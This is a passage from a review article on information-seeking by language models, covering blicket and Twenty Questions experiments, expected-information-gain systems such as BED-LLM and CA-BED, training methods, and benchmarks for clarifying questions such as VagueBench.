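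| Five without reasoning | 19 | 25 | 13 |

The average improvement from 42% to 56% reported in the abstract applies only to the models with reasoning. For them, the prompts increased both the share of contradicting tests and the success rate, which is good evidence that one-sided testing was a cause of failure. The prompts may also have helped in other ways, such as by making models reason longer. Qwen3-8B generated 58% more tokens per turn when told to try the opposite. But QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% while generating fewer tokens, so longer reasoning can't be the only explanation.

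Success also depended on more than avoiding one-sided tests. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though its contradicting tests fell from 50 to 14 for every 100 that fitted its guess. A set that fits the guess can still be informative, because if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, the set may get a no and prove the guess wrong. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests therefore can't replace EIG.

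### Blickets: poor tests or poor conclusions?

Psychologists designed the blicket test to study how children learn about causes. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. It needs only one blicket under an "any" rule, but every blicket under an "all" rule. The player moves objects on and off, watches the light and then says which objects are blickets. With eight objects, there are 512 possible combinations of blickets and rule, or 9 bits of uncertainty.

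*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave this test to models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. The models did worse under "all" rules. A program that always made the move with the highest EIG solved every game and needed a similar number of moves for both kinds of rule, so "all" rules are not inherently much harder. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 sometimes eliminated possibilities more slowly than a player who moved at random.

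The models then received the program's observations, so they only had to draw the conclusion. Every model became more accurate under the "all" rules, which shows that poor exploration had caused some of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 became almost perfect, so its main weakness was choosing tests. GPT-4o still did worse under "all" rules than under "any" rules, so it also had trouble drawing the right conclusion from ideal evidence.

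A second experiment changed the model's starting belief. The model first listed many different explanations, which received equal weight, and then chose moves to eliminate as many as possible. When the list was long enough, the model explored better and did equally well under both rules. This supports the idea that models start with too much confidence in "any" rules. But the procedure also kept the explanations in view and told the model to eliminate them, and the experiment does not show which change mattered most.

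GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models picked up their preference for "any" rules from text written by adults. Adults also lean towards these rules when the evidence is ambiguous, while four-year-olds are more willing to accept an "all" rule. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the training text.

In the study's test, models that made more moves tended to be less accurate, so stopping too early was probably not the main problem. Longer responses were also associated with lower accuracy. This doesn't prove that reasoning hurt accuracy, because harder games may produce both long responses and mistakes.

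### Lack of planning

The program that solved every blicket game was greedy, looking only one move ahead, so a lack of planning can't explain why models failed those games. The simulations by Nelson and colleagues support this conclusion, because in small games the greedy first question was usually part of a best plan.

Planning may matter more when an early question limits which later ones are useful. Comparisons with optimal play can't isolate the effect of poor planning, because a model that misjudges how questions split the possibilities also needs extra questions. A better experiment would let a model look several questions ahead without changing its beliefs or the questions available to it. Until researchers run such experiments, lack of planning remains the least supported of the six explanations.

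### Where strong models match people

These weaknesses don't keep every model below human level. GPT-5 outscored people in Battleship and did well in a blicket test in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). In this version, 102 adults and six models experimented with four objects and had to identify both the blickets and the rule.

| Player | "Any" rule solved (%) | "All" rule solved (%) | Average tests in solved "all" games |
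|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94 | 67 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96 | 63 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 100 | 33 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 46 | 4 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 solved more "all" games than the average adult and used slightly fewer tests. Neither was very efficient, because there were only 32 possible explanations, and five tests would have been enough if each had split the remaining ones evenly. The other five models solved fewer "all" games than people did, although GPT-5-mini came close.

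The paper reports that even strong models generally scored below the "top" people on all rules, but it defines those people as the ones with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's lead over the average adult is also less certain than it looks, because its 24 games per rule were six arrangements of blickets, each played four times at a setting that makes a model's output vary very little.

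People had some of the same weaknesses as models. Adults who solved the "all" games ran 11.2 tests on average, compared with 9.6 for everyone who faced that rule. Those who failed must have averaged only about six, which suggests that many stopped too early.

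## Choosing better questions by calculation or training

A model that generates a good question but asks a worse one would do better if something else chose the question. Since 2024, researchers have built several systems in which a program scores the model's candidate questions and picks one. More recently, they have trained models on such scores so that the models can ask the better question directly.

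### One turn, step by step

The systems differ in detail but share a basic procedure:

1. The model lists candidates that fit the answers so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. It estimates how likely each reply to each question would be if each candidate were the Target.
4. A program turns these estimates into an EIG for every question and asks the one with the highest.
5. The program updates the belief after the reply, and the next turn begins.

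Suppose an otter, a beaver, a shark and a turtle remain, each with a probability of 25%. The model proposes three questions and estimates the chance of a yes for each animal.

| Question | Otter (%) | Beaver (%) | Shark (%) | Turtle (%) | Entropy of the reply | Average entropy once the Target is known | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
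| Does it build dams? | 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Is it cute? | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The program asks whether the animal is a mammal. After a yes, Bayes' rule raises the probabilities of the otter and the beaver to 49.5% each and lowers those of the other two to 0.5% each, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.08. The answer to the cuteness question is just as hard to predict, but mostly because people disagree about what is cute.

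The program can only choose among the questions it receives. If the model had proposed only the last two, the program would have asked about dams.

### BED-LLM

The best-known system of this kind is BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It needs no training. One model lists the candidates, writes the questions and estimates the replies, with a target of at least 15 candidates and 15 questions per turn.

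Generating the list of candidates takes the most care. When Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted two earlier replies, it kept naming the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore asks for a varied list in a single request. It then checks each candidate against every earlier reply and discards any candidate for which the model gives one of those replies a probability below 20%. In one game, the Target was a man associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini's list included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, and the check removed both.

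Candidates that pass the check stay on the list for the next turn. If too few remain, the model adds more, in up to three rounds. In the example with four animals, a yes to the question about mammals would remove the shark and the turtle completely, and the model might then add a seal. This is cruder than Bayes' rule, but it brings in candidates that the model had not generated before.

The model sees the list of candidates when it writes questions, and its instructions are to split the list roughly in half. When it estimates a reply, it sees only the candidate and the question. Also showing it the earlier conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. A short list seems to be enough for ranking questions. In one game, ranking five questions with ten candidates gave the same order as ranking them with 85.

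Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model played 100 games of Twenty Questions in each of three categories, knowing only the category. The table shows the average success rate of the six models and how long Qwen2.5-72B took to play the 100 games about animals.

| How the system chose questions | Animals (%) | Celebrities (%) | Things (%) | Time for 100 games |
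|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks directly | 36 | 28 | 27 | 26 min |
| Model reasons, then asks | 44 | 41 | 34 | 35 min |
| Model picks from its own proposals | 50 | 35 | 30 | 45 min |
| Program picks the most even split | 75 | 52 | 40 | 2 h 31 min |
| Program picks the least predictable reply | 76 | 55 | 42 | 2 h 46 min |
| Program picks the highest EIG (BED-LLM) | 86 | 74 | 52 | 2 h 29 min |
| Highest EIG, but with unchecked candidates | 33 | 29 | 18 | 3 h 11 min |

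BED-LLM had the highest success rate for every model in every category. It averaged 71% over all 18 combinations, compared with 30% for direct prompting, but took 5.6 times as long. The gain of 40 percentage points is slightly more than the 37.4 that the paper reports in its introduction.

Scoring questions by full EIG instead of by the entropy of the reply added 13 points on average. But the same formula did worse than direct prompting when the program didn't check whether the candidates were consistent with the Answerer's earlier replies.

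The researchers also tried estimating EIG by asking the model how probable each candidate would be after each possible reply. This version averaged 42% and took about 17 times as long as BED-LLM, which supports their choice to ask instead how probable each reply would be for each candidate.

BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model answered the questions. This matters because BED-LLM uses the Questioner to predict replies, and a real user won't answer exactly as predicted. With Qwen2.5-72B and a limit of 50 questions, the other methods partly caught up, since most of them eventually solved the easier games.

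In a second test, the Answerer played one of 200 users, with a profile based on real film ratings. The Questioner asked five multiple-choice questions about the user's taste in films, then recommended ten films, which the Answerer scored from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, though direct prompting did relatively better here than in Twenty Questions. Choosing the question with the least predictable reply brought no improvement. That rule can favour irrelevant questions, such as one about ice cream. The scores came from a model playing a user, so they are only indirect evidence that real people would like the films.

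### Looking several questions ahead

BED-LLM is greedy, meaning that it chooses each question without considering later ones. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier system that does consider them. For each proposed question, the model writes follow-up questions for a yes answer and for a no answer, and continues this way for up to three steps. A program scores each question in the resulting tree by how evenly it splits the candidates. The system then asks the proposed question whose branches have the highest average score.

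The table shows the results for GPT-4 when it could see the full list of candidates. GPT-4 also played the Answerer.

| Task | Direct prompting (% solved) | Uncertainty of Thoughts (% solved) | Turns in solved games, direct | Turns in solved games, Uncertainty of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, 111 common Targets | 50.5 | 71.2 | 13.1 | 10.8 |
| Twenty Questions, 1,854 things | 30.5 | 37.5 | 13.1 | 14.4 |
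| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 91.3 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Diagnosis, 15 diseases | 72.3 | 88.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 43.7 | 67.3 | 13.4 | 7.8 |

The method helped less when GPT-4 had to supply the candidates itself, raising the model's success rate from 48.6% to 55.3% with the 111 common Targets. Hu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 38.1% across five models. Their results show an average absolute gain of about 11 percentage points.

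Building the tree takes many tokens. A pruned version that explored fewer branches used about half as many and solved 62.2% of the games with common Targets, so it kept just over half of the gain.

After each reply, this system permanently removes every candidate that the model thinks the reply contradicts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19.

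Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, address this problem with a system that lowers a candidate's probability instead of removing it. The model estimates the probability of each reply for each candidate, and the program adjusts the estimate:

adjusted probability = 0.7 × estimate + 0.3

If the model rates a reply as impossible for the otter, the otter's weight falls to 30% of its previous value, not to zero, so later replies can raise it again. The search stops when one candidate reaches a probability of 80% or the budget runs out.

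CA-BED looks two steps ahead and considers three questions at each step. With yes/no replies, the tree has 6 branches after one step and 36 after two, and a third step would make 216. CA-BED averages over the possible replies because it can't control them, but assumes that it will ask the best follow-up question. Uncertainty of Thoughts averages over both the replies and the follow-up questions, so a promising first question gets a lower score if the model also wrote weak follow-ups.

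Arnould and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both Questioner and Answerer. Their tests covered 111 Targets in Twenty Questions and the 100 detective cases from AR-Bench. In one version of CA-BED, the model could write multiple-choice questions instead of yes/no questions.

| Method | Detective cases (% solved) | Twenty Questions (% solved) | Questions in solved games of Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
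| Direct prompting | 27.6 | 57.7 | 7.7 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 29.0 | 60.4 | 7.1 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts with adjusted probabilities | 33.0 | 90.1 | 12.3 |
| CA-BED | 46.0 | 82.9 | 11.7 |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 38.0 | 89.2 | 8.1 |

In Twenty Questions, the adjustment accounts for most of the improvement. It raised the older method from 60.4% to 90.1%, which is at least as high as CA-BED's result. The adjusted method needed about five more questions per solved game, because the program requires more evidence to reach high confidence. CA-BED did better in the detective cases, where suspects' statements are often ambiguous, but with 100 cases the margins of error overlap.

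Multiple-choice questions shortened the games because each reply could carry more than 1 bit of information. They worked less well in the detective cases, apparently because the model had difficulty writing answer options that did not overlap.

Every calculated method in the table looks two steps ahead, and the table has no greedy version of CA-BED, so the comparison doesn't show whether planning helped. The gains over direct prompting also held for two other small models from 2026. CA-BED raised the success rate in Twenty Questions from 28.8% to 82.0% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 61.3% to 82.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and used about three more questions per game with each model.

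### Training on pairs of questions

These systems repeat the calculation on every turn of every conversation. The alternative is to do it in advance, while training the model.

Mazzaccara and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, could be trained to ask more informative questions. The model played games with eight candidates and, for each question it wrote, labelled the correct reply for every candidate. It kept writing questions until one split the candidates evenly, which gives an expected information gain (EIG) of 1 bit. This produced 55,000 pairs, each with one 1-bit question and one below 0.8 bits. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the better item of each pair and less likely to produce the other.

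| Test | Solved before training (%) | Solved after training (%) | Questions in solved games, before | Questions in solved games, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar categories | 56.7 | 68.9 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Things from new categories | 51.1 | 61.1 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Celebrities | 71.1 | 72.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 candidates | 44.4 | 51.1 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 29 candidates | 17.2 | 31.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |

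The model had never trained on celebrities, yet it needed 2.5 fewer questions to identify them. The result for 29 candidates is much less certain, because it is based on nine wins instead of five in 29 games, and the average expected information gain fell slightly.

Weak examples were important in training. When the researchers trained the model only on games made up of perfect questions, its questions became more informative, but its success rate at identifying the Target fell to between 42% and 47% in the first three tests, below the untrained model's. So a model can imitate good questions without learning to use the replies.

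### Putting the calculation into the model's weights

Amortisation means training a model to make choices that would otherwise require a calculation each time. In July 2026, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues applied it to two sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. The model writes eight continuations from the same point in a game, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average. The score combines the question's EIG, calculated much as in BED-LLM, with a reward for naming the Target quickly.

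The training games covered 20 categories, including musical instruments, cities and vegetables. The test used animals and plants, which were not among them.

| Model and category | Untrained (% solved) | Trained (% solved) | Untrained with BED-LLM (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7B, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14B, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14B, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

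Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but raised the larger one's by only a few points. Both models ran as fast as before, whereas BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. In one game where the hidden animal was a honey bee, the untrained 14B model spent most of its 20 questions asking about one kind of mammal after another, from deer to hippopotamuses. The trained version asked whether the animal was a mammal and later whether it had wings, and it named the bee on its eleventh question.

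Better questions may not fully explain the trained 7B model's improvement, because it also guessed specific items more often. The reward for naming the Target would have encouraged these guesses regardless of their EIG. Hartmann and colleagues did not train separate versions with each reward. Their models gained less than one point on the medical cases in MediQ.

In October 2026, *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* introduced AR-BED, which changed this approach in two ways. It trained the model's reasoning before each question as well as the question itself. It also calculated the EIG scores outside the model, using a fixed list of 200 animals and GPT-5's estimates of the replies, so that a small model would not have to learn from its own mistaken beliefs.

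The researchers trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, only on animals. They then tested it on animals that had not been Targets in training, and on plants, celebrities and countries. The trained model had a higher success rate than the untrained one in all four categories. Switching on reasoning in the untrained model lowered its success rate in every category, so reasoning alone does not explain the improvement. Training the model to ask without reasoning helped with animals, celebrities and countries but made it worse at plants.

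A game took 39 seconds with AR-BED and 2,376 seconds with BED-LLM, which is 61 times as long. BED-LLM improved this small model only modestly. The ratio is much larger than the 5.6 that Choudhury and colleagues measured against direct prompting, so it evidently depends heavily on the model and the software.

The list used for scoring strongly influenced what the model learned. In one experiment, the researchers replaced it with a list of 100 mammals but still told the model that the category was animals. "Is it a mammal?" then earned almost no reward in training, since every candidate was one. This model did much worse than the untrained one on other animals. It was also worse at identifying mammals than a model trained on 100 varied animals.

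Rewarding expected gain generally worked better than rewarding realised gain, as one would expect if lucky replies make the training signal noisy. Celebrities were the exception. In a task where the player must first obtain information that is useless on its own, a model trained with rewards covering the next two questions learned to do so and clearly beat the greedy version, whose rewards covered only one. Looking ahead helped less in Twenty Questions.

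For a test on MediQ, the researchers trained another version on guessing games about diseases. It asked a simulated patient five questions, and GPT-5 then chose the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions that were not in the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training games. The gains were only four cases out of 95 and five out of 92, so chance could explain them. The main comparison also doesn't include accuracy when no questions are asked.

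### Learning from a program that calculates

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a program's games in three kinds of puzzle. The program, which they ran in November 2026, played by updating a belief and choosing the question with the highest EIG. In the main version, they also trained the model to write down the program's belief before each move.

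| Puzzle | Measure | Untrained model | Trained model | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out three hidden circuits | Solved (%) | 0 | 93 | 100 |
| Recommend a film after ten comparisons | Rank of the film (0 is best) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Find a secret word among 40 | Average guesses | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Models that learned from the EIG program consistently did better than models that learned from a program asking random questions. They also did better than models that learned from Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger language model. Writing down the belief helped substantially in puzzles where the model had to draw a further conclusion from the replies, but it made little difference for the circuits, where the replies make up most of the solution.

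All the test puzzles were new, but they were of the same three kinds as the training puzzles. When Li and colleagues trained a model on two kinds and tested it on the third, little of the skill carried over. The successes with plants and countries therefore suggest only that a model can learn to play Twenty Questions about new subjects. It is still unclear whether a model can learn to ask good questions in general.

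### What the gains reveal about a model

If a model does much better when a program does nothing but choose among the model's own questions, the model could already write good questions but did not choose them. BED-LLM tests this directly by comparing its full system with a version that produces candidates and questions by the same procedure but lets the model choose the question. The average success rate was 39% when the model chose and 71% when the program did. These models evidently judged their own questions poorly, as Llama-4-Scout did in Battleship.

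Comparing BED-LLM with direct prompting does not support the same conclusion, because BED-LLM changes more than how questions are chosen. It also gives the model a checked list of candidates to use while writing questions, and a better list to guess from at the end. Without the check, the average success rate was 27%, slightly below direct prompting, so much of the total gain depended on checking the candidates.

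Selection also benefits from repeated attempts. If a model writes a good question only 10% of the time, 15 independent attempts have a 79% chance of including at least one. A large gain from selection therefore shows that the model can write good questions, but not that it usually does.

CA-BED's higher success rate may come more from drawing better conclusions than from asking better questions. Arnould and colleagues gave finished conversations to DeepSeek's reasoning model and asked it to name the Target. With conversations from direct prompting, it was right in 95% of the detective cases and 95% of the games of Twenty Questions, compared with 43% and 86% with conversations from CA-BED. The direct prompting conversations often included guesses that the Answerer had confirmed, which made the Target easier to name. Even so, many of the games that direct prompting lost seem to have contained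 enough information to identify the Target.

A lack of improvement also doesn't prove that the model's questions were all poor. In the tests by Hartmann and colleagues, BED-LLM lowered the 14B model's success rate with animals from 35.0% to 26.4%. The model is very unlikely to have lost the ability to write the questions it asked before. It is more likely that the program scored them badly or guessed at the wrong time. The rules also differed from those of the original study, where the model could state its best guess after every turn without using up a question.

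Training is harder to interpret because it changes the model. A model that improves may have learned to choose better among questions it could already write, to write new ones, or to guess sooner. The study by Mazzaccara and colleagues comes closest to showing that the ability was already there, because Llama 2 wrote all the perfect questions in its own training data, although it could keep trying until it found one.

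Most of the models in these experiments were small or dated from 2024, and stronger models may have less to gain. GPT-5's score in Battleship did not improve significantly when a program picked its questions. A tester can check more directly whether selection would help a particular model by scoring all of its proposed questions along with the one it asks.

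## Measuring clarifying questions about unclear requests

The systems in the previous section look for one Target among a set of candidates, and most treat every bit of information as equally useful. A user who tells an assistant to clear out some old files also has something definite in mind, but nobody has a list of everything the user might mean. Each question takes some of the user's time, and the assistant can always guess instead. A test of clarifying questions therefore has to score both the decision to ask and the question.

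### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a request has two possible readings, one 60% likely and the other 40%, and a question that takes the user one minute would settle which is right. The question's expected information gain (EIG) is 0.97 bits. An assistant that acts without asking should choose the likelier reading and will be wrong 40% of the time. Whether it should ask first depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do compared with taking a minute of the user's time.

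| Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss from acting at once | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| 2.5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | Either |
| 2 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 1 minute | Act |

The EIG is the same in every row, so it can't tell the assistant what to do. Dutta and colleagues state the general rule as a theorem. Let R(b) be the lowest expected loss that any available action offers under belief b, and let b_a be the belief after answer a. Asking question q is better than acting at once when

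R(b) − Σ P(a | q) × R(b_a) > cost of q

The left side is the expected loss that the question avoids, usually called its value of information. It equals the EIG only when the assistant's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth. A tester who ranks questions by EIG in effect assumes this loss and ignores any loss caused by asking.

A question that can't change the assistant's action has no value, however informative it is. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the user's reply identifies the right one only 80% of the time. If the reply favours the rarer reading, that reading's probability rises only to 31%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the assistant should act on the more likely reading whatever the user replies, so the question has no value even though its EIG is 0.10 bits.

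The best action is not always the one that fits the most likely reading of a request. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the user with the old files wants to delete them and a 5% chance that the user wants to archive them. A wrong deletion loses the user 200 minutes, while a wrong archiving loses only one, because the user can still delete the files. The expected loss is therefore 10 minutes for deleting and 0.95 minutes for archiving. If asking a question takes one minute, the assistant should archive the files without asking.

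*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people weigh uncertainty and cost in a similar way, and ask a question when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information. No question can be worth more than this loss, which is four minutes in the first row of the table.

### Estimating the value of a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the quantities in this rule. Each model assigns a probability to each possible intent, predicts the replies to several questions and revises its probabilities after each predicted reply. The system asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it, or acts if none does.

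One of their tests combined guessing games about 100 animals, where a correct answer is worth 1 point, with diagnoses among 15 diseases, where it is worth 10. A rule that stops asking questions at a fixed level of confidence ignores this difference. The table compares Gemini's scores under the value rule and under the best of several simpler rules.

| Cost per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Score of the value rule |
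|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The researchers tuned the simpler rules separately for each cost, which makes the value rule's lead in the first three rows more impressive. The value rule lost in the last two rows, and at the highest cost it did worse than never asking. With accurate estimates, it would not on average ask questions that cost more than they are worth, so Gemini probably overestimated how much the replies would help. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diagnoses than for animals, so the estimates were weakest for the highest-stakes decisions.

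How much effort a question takes from the user is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty to messages within a word budget, then a penalty that rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. Both formulas are based on assumptions about users' effort rather than measurements of it.

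### Paying only for information that the result uses

Besides their attribute-table games, Dutta and colleagues ran a small experiment in which some information was worthless by design. A model had to write a product description from a name and three feature phrases. The user had hidden preferences for tone (formal or friendly), length (short or medium), and format (bullet points or a paragraph). The system could ask about each preference, and a simulated user always answered truthfully.

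A program then checked the description's feature phrases, format and length, but not its tone. At the start, a question about tone was as informative as one about format, since both choices were evenly balanced, but knowing the tone could not help the description pass.

The best policy gave format a weight of 1, length 0.6 and tone 0.25. It multiplied each weight by the remaining entropy and divided the result by the number of tokens the question used. The researchers tuned its stopping point on 24 tasks and tested it on 24 others. It passed nine of these (37.5%), compared with one (4.2%) when the system asked nothing. It used about 219 tokens per task, including those counted for each question, compared with 112 without questions.

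The improvement is large, but the researchers chose the weights themselves and favoured what the program checked. Without questions, the default format and length should have been right in about six of the 24 tasks, but only one description passed. Missing information was therefore not the only problem, since the model evidently failed some tasks even when it had guessed both correctly.

### VagueBench: hiding parts of real requests

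Testers can't list every reading of a real request, but if they remove parts of a complete request, they know exactly what is missing. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built the VagueBench benchmark this way in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*.

They began with over 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant and kept the 4,930 that were complete enough. Language models labelled each request's intents, meaning what the user wants done, and its details, such as a budget or a format. The average request had 1.4 intents and 4.6 details. The researchers then made two vaguer versions of each:

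- **Hidden intent.** This version keeps the details but obscures the task. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications becomes a request to "work on" the article, with the same details. On average, 77% of the labelled information remains.
- **Hidden intent and details.** This version keeps little more than the topic, as in "Help me work on this article". On average, 19% of the information remains.

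A simulated user has the complete request and reveals a hidden item only if the model's question matches it. The user answers other questions with replies such as "you decide for me". The model can take up to ten turns.

VagueBench reports three measures separately. The ask rate is the share of requests that the model first responds to with a question. Efficiency is the number of hidden items recovered per question, counted only when the model asks. If three questions recover two items, the efficiency is 0.67. Answer coverage scores the final answer against the complete request from 0 to 1, penalising omissions and unsupported assumptions.

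The test set contains 250 requests in all three versions. In the table, efficiency and coverage are for the vaguest version.

| Model | Asked, hidden intent (%) | Asked, hidden intent and details (%) | Asked, complete request (%) | Items per question | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | – | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | – | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | – | 0.80 | 0.54 |
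| Three other open models | 0.8–2.0 | 1.2–3.6 | – | 0.21–0.35 | 0.35–0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with DialogGRPO | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Without special prompting or training, none of the seven models asked a clarifying question in more than 11% of vague cases. Larger models did not consistently ask more often, which fits the explanation that training rewards immediate answers. Efficiency scores are unreliable for models that seldom ask; Gemini's 0.80, for example, comes from only nine conversations.

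The prompt made Qwen3.5-27B ask far more often, but not more selectively. It asked clarifying questions on 42.8% of the complete requests and 38.4% of those with a hidden intent. The increase would have looked like a clear improvement in a test without complete requests.

It is less certain that the models should have asked every time. Two people judged that at least 96% of a sample of 100 vague requests needed a clarifying question, but they could see the complete request beside the vague one, so they knew what was missing. The benchmark also assigns no penalty to asking a question or guessing wrong. In a chat, a user can often correct a poor first answer in a few seconds, so answering immediately may sometimes be better.

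Efficiency doesn't measure the user's effort either. When one question matches several hidden items, the simulated user reveals them all. A model that asks for the city, occasion and budget together can therefore get credit for three items with one question, although a real user would have to answer three things.

### Training a model to ask when something is missing

The last row of the table shows DialogGRPO, a training method that Zhang and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark. For each training request, a stronger model that can see the hidden items proposes several questions at each point in the conversation. The simulated user replies to each question, and the conversation continues from every reply that reveals something new. This produces a tree of conversations, which the researchers turn into a smaller graph by merging conversations that have revealed the same items.

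Each question's score combines the number of new items it reveals, up to a limit, with the average result of the conversations that follow it, measured by coverage minus a penalty for length. The method compares each question with the alternatives at the same point in the conversation and trains the model to favour questions that score above average. Because the conversations already exist, training doesn't require a simulated user to reply live.

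The trained model asked clarifying questions for 88% to 91% of vague requests. It rarely asked them unnecessarily, doing so for 13 of 250 complete requests (5.2%). Removing the forward-looking part of the score lowered coverage by 0.06 to 0.07, so counting new items was not enough on its own.

Better questions can explain only part of the gain in coverage. Coverage rose from 0.58 to 0.74 even on complete requests, which the trained model rarely questioned. That gain of 0.16 is about as large as the 0.15 gain on requests with a hidden intent. Training seems to have taught the model to use the information in a request more fully as well as to ask for more. The evidence that better questions helped is stronger for the vaguest requests, where coverage rose by 0.29.

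The skill carried over only partly to another dataset, AmbigQA, where the trained model's ask rate on ambiguous factual questions rose from 1.1% to 16.3%. The simulated user was also cooperative, and Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with people, who may give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

### Scoring a question by the user's true goal

VagueBench counts hidden items, but some matter more than others. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much closer an exchange brings a model to the user's true goal. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to assist a separate agent that handles retail and airline requests with software tools. After each tool result, the small model can ask the user a question or ask nothing.

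The score requires a written description of the true goal. A model calculates how probable that text is before and after the exchange:

score = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)]

Here L is the number of tokens in the description, so longer goals don't automatically get larger scores. If the typical probability per token rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the score is 0.26 bits per token. Silence scores zero, and an exchange that makes the true goal less probable gets a negative score. This scoring avoids a problem seen in Affordance20Q, where entropy could fall while the belief settled on the wrong answer.

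If the simulated user revealed the goal after any question, a vague request for more information would score as well as a precise one. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that reveals information only when the question is specific and relevant.

Across five agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.0% and asked 1.2 questions per task. The paper reports a gain of 3.7 percentage points, but its individual results give 3.4. An untrained Qwen3-8B asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly. Every agent improved in both domains with the trained model, but the test had only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

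The agent's ability limited how much clarifying questions could help. Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of tasks without clarification, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only 18% when it received the user's full intent at the start. The questions may therefore have recovered nearly everything the agent could use, even though they raised its success rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

### CIGAsk: removing the user's reply

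*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a counterfactual version of this score in a training method called CIGAsk. The model answers questions about texts and tables. In one case, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, got no new information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and found the right figure.

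CIGAsk compares the probability of the correct answer in two versions of the conversation. One contains the user's reply, while the other contains the same question with the reply removed:

score = log P(answer | conversation with reply) − log P(answer | conversation without reply)

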